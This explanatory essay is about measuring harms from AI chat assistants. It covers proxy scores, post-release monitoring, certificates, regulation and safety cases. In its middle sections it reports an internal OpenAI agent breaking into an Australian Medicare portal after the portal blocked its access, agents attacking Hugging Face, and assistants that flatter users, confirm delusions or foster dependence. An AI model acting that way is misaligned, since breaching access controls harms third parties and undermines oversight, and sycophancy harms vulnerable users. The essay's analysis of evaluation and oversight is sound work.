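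Their proposals are sensible even without these claims. Benchmarks would expire unless someone showed they were still valid, and independent reviewers would regularly check whether each metric still measured what it was meant to measure. Evaluators would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score.

### When improving one harm improves another

Choosing models by their scores can reduce or increase an unmeasured harm. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of the distress assistant and releases the one with the best reply score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. If versions with better reply scores tend to do slightly worse on dependence, with a correlation of −0.3, the chosen version will on average be about 0.46 standard deviations worse than the mean on dependence.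 With a correlation of +0.3, it will on average be about 0.46 better, and with no correlation, the choice will make no difference to dependence on average.

A shared cause, such as a general disposition to avoid hurting people, could make the correlation positive. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar case, in which tasks make each other easier and rewarding the measured task more strongly also benefits the unmeasured one. Stewart and colleagues' audit of 81 models offers some support, since models that did well on plain harmful requests usually also did well on those hidden in a longer scenario.

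More recently, OpenAI tested the model Astra against attackers that it had kept out of training. Half of the prompts in a fixed set of attacks came from such an attacker, and in a test with longer conversations, OpenAI used attackers quite different from those in training. Astra resisted better than earlier models in both tests. This is good evidence that training against some methods of manipulation also protects against others. But the fixed prompts asked for help with violence and with biological and cyber attacks, which are familiar targets of safety training. OpenAI varied the method of attack but not the kind of harm, so the results don't show whether training would also reduce a harm it didn't target, such as dependence.

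In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That suggests a general improvement in conduct, although Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

Refusals show why it can matter to measure both sides of a trade-off. In Desai and colleagues' comparison, models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But OpenAI was measuring both, and could reject any version that improved on one measure by getting worse on the other.

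A developer could look for a shared cause more directly by deliberately leaving a measurable harm out of training. It might train several versions of the distress assistant without using the emotional-reliance score, then check whether that score improved whenever the other scores did. If it did, the developer would have some reason to expect similar gains on harms that resemble emotional reliance. The developer should keep these versions in the laboratory, because users could become dependent on a version whose score got worse.

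## Can monitoring after release supply the missing outcomes?

A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably not appear in a study of 1,000 people. Mills Rodrigo reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so the same harm would affect about 9,000 of them. Monitoring after release can therefore detect harms that are too rare for any test to find. It also includes the vulnerable and unpredictable people whom test designers leave out, and it can continue for as long as people use the product.

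Harms that occur after release count as evidence only if someone notices them, traces them to the product and reports them. Drug regulators have relied on people to do this for decades, and most harms from drugs are never reported.

### What drug monitoring misses

Stegenga points out that the FDA can approve a drug after only two trials that show some benefit, so most evidence of harm comes from patients who take the drug afterwards. Much of that evidence depends on voluntary reports from doctors. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), by Hazell and Shakir, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

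That range makes the reports hard to interpret. If a regulator receives 60 reports about a drug and 94 percent of reactions go unreported, about 1,000 patients had the reaction. If 82 percent go unreported, the number is about 330, and if 98 percent do, it is 3,000.

Doctors often fail to report severe reactions too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of 674 cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. Yet in one Australian study of severe skin reactions, 71.6 percent of 81 cases had a report. Because reporting rates vary so much, a regulator can't estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying every count of reports by the same number. A rise in reports doesn't always mean a rise in harm, either. If news coverage prompts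 doctors to report 12 percent of reactions instead of 6 percent, reports will double even if the number of reactions stays the same. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems and note that it depends strongly on what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

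Better habits among doctors would not help detect the harm from Stegenga's drug that makes everyone gain two pounds, because no single patient can tell that the drug caused the gain. Comparing groups can reveal such an effect. Suppose the distress assistant shortens people's weekly conversations with friends by ten minutes, and the weekly total normally has a standard deviation of 300 minutes across people. A study would need about 14,000 users in each group to have 80 percent power to detect the change. A large developer has that many users, but it would have to ask them how much time they spend talking with friends.

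### What developers have measured in real use

The October 2025 figures on ChatGPT users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to what signs of distress look like, used them to search live traffic, and estimated how often those signs appeared. It also estimated how much less often the updated model's replies broke its policy, compared with the August version:

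| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in policy-breaking replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

Such rare signs are difficult to count. Suppose that 100 in every million messages show real signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. It will flag about 1,090 messages, nearly eleven times the true number. If an engineer then halves the false alarms, the count will drop to about 590, and users' mental health may appear to have improved. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms, and warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones. Judging which replies are bad is also hard. Clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with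 one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing coins.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators, looked for something closer to an outcome. It examined conversations in which users may lose their independent judgement by coming to believe something false, adopting the assistant's values in place of their own, or acting against their own values. Language models screened and rated 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025.

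The assistant created a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300), for example by confirming a delusion. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, the user had done something that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted and regretting it at once.

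Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the assistant. The ratings are also approximate. They fell within one level of a human rater's in more than 95 percent of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call moderate could count as severe. Because there are so few severe conversations, such errors could change the rate a lot.

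The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, while users who had acted against their values gave lower ratings. A developer that relies on complaints may therefore learn about messages users regretted but count conversations that led to false beliefs as successes. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. As with drug reports, the researchers can't tell whether the harm grew or whether more vulnerable people started leaving ratings.

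OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2 percent of teenagers used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. Some of those users would have left without the reminder. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group and comparing the two groups.

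On the same day, the charity Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

### What happened to the person afterwards

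None of these measurements covers what happens to users after the conversation ends. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a newer figure from OpenAI, which says its newer models follow its policies in about 99 percent of replies in long conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. The users in those conversations were simulated, so this figure doesn't cover later outcomes either.

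Even with real users, a bad outcome may follow a good reply. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examines the chats of a Florida student charged with murder after a shooting in April 2025 that killed two people. He has pleaded not guilty. Over the previous year he exchanged more than 6,600 messages with ChatGPT. When he wrote about his despair, it answered with sympathy and suggested crisis lines, which is roughly what graders look for when they test replies. A grader could not have told from those replies that he was getting worse. ChatGPT also answered his questions about guns on the morning of the attack, which a test of its replies should catch.

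Following users after release would not by itself show how the assistant had affected them. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, mentions at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and cautions that the link doesn't establish a cause. Suppose an assistant has 900 million users, and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the assistant had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, another 810 would die, and nobody could identify them by reading individual cases. The assistant could also prevent 810 deaths, and nobody could identify those people either.

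People outside the technology companies have little data for monitoring harm after release. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the public's ignorance on the companies' deliberate secrecy. A researcher who wanted to link conversations to hospital records would need the companies' data and users' consent to a serious intrusion into their privacy.

### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

Reports can be slow even when the harm leaves a record and nobody disputes the cause. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal blocked its access to some information. The agent retrieved non-public files, though Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records, and the government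 called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI found the break-in through a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed an address the Australian agency kept for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

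OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the intrusion and another four to tell the agency. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Australia's own systems had not detected it, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The agent was not a public product and lacked the usual safeguards, so we can infer little from the case about ChatGPT's customers. But a break-in is among the easier harms to monitor because the developer has a log of every step, whereas it has no record of a user deciding one evening not to call a friend.

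### When a good score cancels the experiment

A developer can also lose outcome data by relying on its proxies. Under Schultzberg's release rule, changes with large gains in test score skip the A/B test, so the company never learns how they affected users. It still tests changes with middling scores, but those results can stay the same even after large score gains stop benefiting users.

This could easily happen with the distress assistant. Small gains in the reply score might come from better advice, while the largest gains might come from a new style that pleases the grader and makes users dependent. The A/B tests would cover only the small gains.

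Schultzberg proposes testing a random share of these releases anyway. If engineers chose which releases to audit, they might pick the ones they already doubted, and the results would not represent the rest.

The share of releases audited also has to be fairly large. In his main example, about 7 percent of changes are released on the score alone, so a company that makes 200 changes a year would release 14 this way. If it audits one in five, it does about three audits a year. If the proxy has drifted so far that 30 percent of these releases do harm, the company needs nine audits for a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful release. That would take more than three years, or about 15 months if it audits every second release. An audit helps only if the A/B test records the harm and includes enough people to detect it.

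### Are control groups possible for serious harms?

Suppose that one user in 10,000 suffers a serious harm during a study, and that an update doubles the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, the developer needs about 235,000 users in each of two groups, or 470,000 in total. A small company can't realistically run a study that large. For ChatGPT, the total is only about 0.05 percent of weekly users, but someone would still have to find out what happened to each of them.

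The study raises an ethical objection because about 24 people in the group with the update would suffer a harm they would otherwise have avoided. About 90,000 people would suffer such a harm if OpenAI released the same update to everyone without a comparison. Developers already assign versions at random to learn which one users prefer, so recording injuries as well would add no new danger, though it would need consent and strong privacy protection. An independent board could stop the study early if one group did clearly worse.

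This defence works only while nobody has good reason to think one version is more dangerous. A developer that believes a new safeguard prevents suicides can't fairly withhold it for a year to measure the effect. If the developer couldn't reach everyone at once, it could introduce the safeguard in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the regions still waiting.

When researchers can't randomly assign people to use a product, they can compare people who chose to use it with people who didn't. Stegenga reports an argument by Vandenbroucke that such studies are more trustworthy for a drug's harms than for its benefits, because doctors prescribe a drug for its expected benefits but can't base that choice on a side effect nobody knows about. In one comparison that Stegenga cites, non-randomised studies gave lower estimates of harm, on average, than randomised trials of similar size.

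The argument works well for an unexpected liver problem but poorly for the distress assistant. People may turn to the assistant because they are lonely, in which case its users would be lonelier than other people even if it did them no harm. Comparing users just before and just after an update avoids some of this problem, since users rarely choose when an update arrives. This comparison would reveal a sudden change better than a dependence that builds over several months.

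### Harms that monitoring finds too late

OpenAI began to withdraw the overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days, probably because people could see the flattery in a single reply. Dependence can't be detected that early, so measuring it could help improve a later version, but the findings would come too late for users who had already lost touch with their friends.

A company may see a warning of violence and still not prevent it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but decided that the case did not show "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and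 police identified the user as the suspect.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports claims that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call the police, which OpenAI denies. The shooting led to 30 new lawsuits, and OpenAI now faces more than 50 over harm to consumers, as Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). These are allegations, and because one attack can lead to 30 suits, the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of harmful events. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, we would also need to know how many similar conversations led to no harm, which requires following up the users whom the company decided not to report.

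Monitoring could observe the harm from a biological weapon only after an attack. A developer can watch for earlier signs, such as a user asking for help evading the screening of DNA orders. But these signs are also proxies, and the developer would need some reason to think that a person planning an attack would ask for such help.

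## What can a certificate of safety validly say?

Monitoring takes months or years, but buyers and regulators usually want an assurance about an AI system on the day it goes on sale. They may get a *certificate*, which is any formal statement by a developer, auditor or regulator that a system meets a safety standard. The wording determines how much evidence the certificate needs:

| Form of claim | Example for the distress assistant | Evidence needed |
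|---|---|---|
| Unqualified: the system is safe | "The assistant is safe" | Good reason to think that every harm that matters is rare or mild, including harms nobody measured |
| Compliance: it meets standard Z | "At least 98 percent of test replies follow the policy" | The results or records that the standard requires |
| Comparative: it is no worse than system X on outcomes Y | "It injures users no more often than last year's version" | Outcomes for comparable users of both systems |
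| Bounded: risk R is below level T in use U, given assumptions A | "Bad advice injures fewer than 1 adult in 100,000 conversations, if..." | An upper limit on that risk in that use, and support for each assumption |

The developer of the distress assistant can't justify the unqualified claim, because it has no upper limit for dependence, worsening delusions or harms that nobody has named.

A compliance claim is usually the easiest to prove, but its value depends on the standard. A restaurant can meet a standard that requires a written hygiene policy and still give its customers food poisoning. A buyer needs to know what the developer had to do to pass, and whether products that pass hurt fewer people than products that fail.

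A comparative claim about injuries takes far more data. No study can show that two injury rates are exactly equal, so the developer has to choose a margin, such as the FDA's limit of 1.3 on the risk ratio for diabetes drugs. If two versions of the assistant are equally harmful, the developer needs about 456 injured people across two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of meeting that limit. If one user in 10,000 is injured during the study, the developer has to follow about 4.6 million users. With the FDA's looser limit of 1.8, about 910,000 users would be enough.

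Small changes can also add up over a series of comparisons. If each of ten updates is 10 percent more harmful than the last, every one could pass with enough data, but the tenth would be 2.6 times as harmful as the original. Comparing every update with the same earlier version avoids this.

### A certificate for the distress assistant

With a bounded claim, the developer can use the evidence it has. Suppose testers run 6,000 independent simulated crisis conversations and find no reply that encourages self-harm. By the rule of three, the assistant encourages self-harm in at most 1 such conversation in 2,000. If graders recognise only half of these replies, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If at most 1 conversation in 100 involves a crisis, and the assistant never encourages self-harm in the others, the limit for all conversations is 1 in 100,000. The developer doesn't know how often encouragement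 leads to an injury, so it assumes the worst, which is that every such conversation does. It could then issue this certificate:

> When adults use the March version of the assistant in English with its crisis filter switched on, its encouragement of self-harm leads to fewer than 1 injury in 100,000 conversations. This is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. We assume that our simulated crises resemble real ones, that our graders recognise at least half of the replies that encourage self-harm, that at most 1 conversation in 100 involves a crisis, that the assistant does not encourage self-harm in other conversations, and that each conversation leads to at most one injured person. We have not measured dependence on the assistant, loss of contact with friends, worsening delusions, missed medical appointments, or harm to anyone other than the user. We do not know an upper limit for these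 harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. This certificate expires after 12 months, or sooner if we change the model, its instructions or the filter.

Readers who dispute an assumption can redo the calculation. For example, if 2 conversations in 100 involve a crisis, the limit becomes 1 in 50,000. The assumptions also need evidence, because otherwise a developer could prove anything by assuming enough. The weakest assumption is probably that simulated crises resemble real ones, because in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, tests with simulated patients did not predict the difficulties real people had.

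The limit of 1 in 100,000 covers only one kind of harm, so it is easy to misread as stricter than the earlier promise of fewer than 1 serious harm in 10,000 conversations. The certificate should therefore list the unmeasured harms next to the number, not in an appendix.

The developer also has to state what it counted. Kaur gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. Users would want that rate, because they receive responses. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found exact counts of both failures and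 trials for only one result.

Kaur's proposed reporting template would also require a developer to state when it could not feasibly run enough tests to show that a harm is rare enough, even if the system passed them all, and to describe the other evidence it relies on. This would be a useful addition to any certificate that mentions biological weapons.

Specifying the use is harder for a chat assistant than for a kettle. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers deliberately design generative AI systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what to measure. A certificate for English-speaking adults gives no assurance about a teenager who lies about his age. Updates cause a similar difficulty. Gasser and colleagues explain in Issues in Science and Technology that FDA guidance for AI-enabled medical devices describes a plan in which the company sets out future changes and how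 it will validate them. A developer with such a plan might not need a new certificate for every small change.

### How much evidence is enough?

People have to choose the limit of 1 in 100,000 and the 95 percent confidence level, because test results don't determine either. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner noted that we want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

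Kaur expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. Releasing the model is then justified only if, after the tests,

odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1/L

Suppose that, after testing, the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. Someone who considers an unsafe release 10 times as bad as a needless delay should release the model, while someone who considers it 100 times as bad should keep testing. They can agree on every fact about the tests and still disagree about whether to call the model safe.

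The amount of testing required also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. With L at 10, an evaluator who starts from even odds needs the tests to shift the odds tenfold, while one who starts from odds of 1 to 5 needs only a twofold shift. In Kaur's comparison of harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the first evaluator needs 458 clean prompts and the second needs 138.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to other people. This is good advice for evaluators, and they partly follow it when they make a bounded claim. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that it is the right one, and may be wrong about that too. The developer of the distress assistant had to accept an estimate of its graders' accuracy before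 it could calculate a limit.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes a study less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. People who grade a chat assistant's borderline replies face the same choice, usually thousands of times in one evaluation.

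Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. A developer can count lost revenue among the costs of a delay, but the revenue it expects from a release is no reason to think the model is safe.

### Who should have to prove what?

Suppose nobody has measured whether the distress assistant makes people dependent. One view is that the developer should have to show that it doesn't. The developer has the conversation logs, chooses when to release the product and earns money from it. Users can't see the logs and may not notice that they are becoming dependent. If critics had to prove harm first, a developer could protect its product by never measuring the harm. Shifting the burden to the developer can produce the missing evidence, as it did when the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs led to heart trials.

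The opposing view is that critics should have to give some evidence of harm before a regulator delays a useful product. A developer can't rule out every imaginable harm, because people could think of new ones faster than anyone could test for them. Delay can also hurt people. Suppose long experience shows that the present assistant causes 3 serious harms a month per 100,000 users, and that a new version causes 2 through the same known routes. With 10 million users, each month of delay would mean 100 more serious harms through those routes.

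The new version might also cause harm in some way nobody has measured. If that would raise its total from 2 to 10, and the probability of this is q, the expected number of harms is

2 + 8q

This is below 3 as long as q is less than 12.5 percent. A regulator who thought q was 5 percent would reduce expected harm by allowing the release, while one who thought it was 20 percent would do so by waiting. Neither number comes from the developer's tests. The calculation also assumes that the new version stays in use. Release would look better if the developer could spot the problem and withdraw the version within a week, but it probably couldn't spot dependence that fast.

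A developer that certifies that its assistant doesn't cause dependence should have evidence for this, and so should a critic who claims that it does. The developer should also pay for the research, because it has the data and the money. Whether users should wait for the results depends on how serious the possible harm is, whether people can recover from it, and what they would use in the meantime. A regulator could allow a release on condition that the developer measures dependence by a certain date, much as in accelerated approval of drugs.

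### What present rules certify

Most current rules are about whether a company follows certain procedures:

| Rule | What the assessor checks | Disclosure of unmeasured harms | Legal effect of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Covers foreseeable risks, but with no explicit duty to list what nobody measured | The provider may sell the system across the EU |
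| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Testing, control of large-scale risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | No explicit duty | No certificate before release |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors must describe the audit's limitations | Relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with a law on catastrophic risk | Developers publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Evidence of compliance |
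| White House accord | Internal controls, with an outside auditor and a board committee | Not among the main commitments | None |

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include programs that select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The distress assistant would probably not count unless its maker sold it as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, and for most of the listed uses it does this itself. The Act requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to include instructions that warn the organisations using the system about circumstances that could create those risks. A foreseeable harm can therefore appear in the instructions even if nobody has measured it. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed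 the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Passing an assessment doesn't legally establish that a system is safe. Under Article 82 of the Act, authorities can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk. Gasser and colleagues approve of the Act's requirements for monitoring and incident reports after release, but they warn against assuming that its risk categories cover everything that could go wrong.

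For general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, the strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market or cause serious harm on a large scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its EU and Californian duties, therefore covers systemic and catastrophic risks. Mass dependence on a chat assistant could arguably count as a systemic risk to public health, but dependence among a few hundred isolated users wouldn't. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to requiring a bounded claim, because companies that sign it agree to explain why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

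Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier rules that rely on developers' own reports. The largest developers will need a published safety framework and annual independent audits from 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the frameworks concern catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, one of the models for the Illinois law, limits that term to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion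 dollars of damage, in a single incident. Under a definition like that, 10,000 people each losing touch with their friends would not count as a catastrophe, because no single incident harms them all.

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate the auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No company has to get an audit, and the state doesn't endorse any AI system. A July analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law covers only audits of the controls a company needs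 to comply with state law.

The limitations section that AB 1405 requires in every audit report is a natural place to list unmeasured harms, but an auditor could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that the audit covered only internal controls. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, courts may treat an audit as a point in a company's favour if somebody sues over harm from its model. If so, a judge should first check whether the auditor looked for that harm.

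Supporters of the laws argue that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association objected to California creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Another new law, SB 1119, is closer to the case of the distress assistant because it requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes.

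The federal approach leaves more to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed what the Associated Press described as an accord for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The clearest rule on unmeasured harms is in another voluntary document, the *AI Risk Management Framework* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It asks organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks they have identified, and to document any they will not or cannot measure. It adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is high or low. The developer of the distress assistant could meet the request for documentation with the third paragraph of its certificate. But the rule applies only to risks that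 somebody has identified.

In March 2026, NIST found that far more resources go to assessing AI systems before release than to monitoring them afterwards, according to Gasser and colleagues. NIST divided this monitoring into six categories, including human factors and large-scale impacts. A regulator could ask a company which of these categories its certificate leaves out.

### How a safety case can reveal a gap, or miss one

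*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Its writers start from a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the distress assistant, the smaller claims might be that bad advice seldom injures anyone, that few users become dependent, that delusions don't get worse, and that no other serious harm is likely. The developer could attach its 6,000 conversations to the claim about bad advice but would have no evidence for the claim about dependence. In a common notation for safety cases, engineers use a small diamond to mark a claim they haven't yet supported. A reviewer can therefore find the gap quickly, whereas a system card would not mention the missing test.

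OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. The documents would cover training the model to behave as intended, keeping it contained and monitoring what it does. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

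Under OpenAI's plan, a member of another team would also write a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, according to a Chinese news article, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could stop the run. If a new problem undermined the argument, OpenAI would begin a planned pause of all the affected runs. By November the company had introduced safety cases, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow down releases.

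Even a good safety case can leave out a harm because of its scope. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A team could therefore write an excellent case that agents won't escape onto the internet during a training run, and never consider whether the resulting assistant will make people dependent on it. This division of work is reasonable if another team has to make the case for deployment, but when the company says it has a safety case, customers may not know which one it means.

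People writing a safety case can also stop looking for dangers because they already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

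A dissent report is a sensible defence against this, but a colleague with the same training may overlook the same harm. For the distress assistant, the developer could ask a psychiatrist or the family of a former user to write one. Even if they know little about reinforcement learning, they are more likely than an engineer to ask what happened to the user's friendships.
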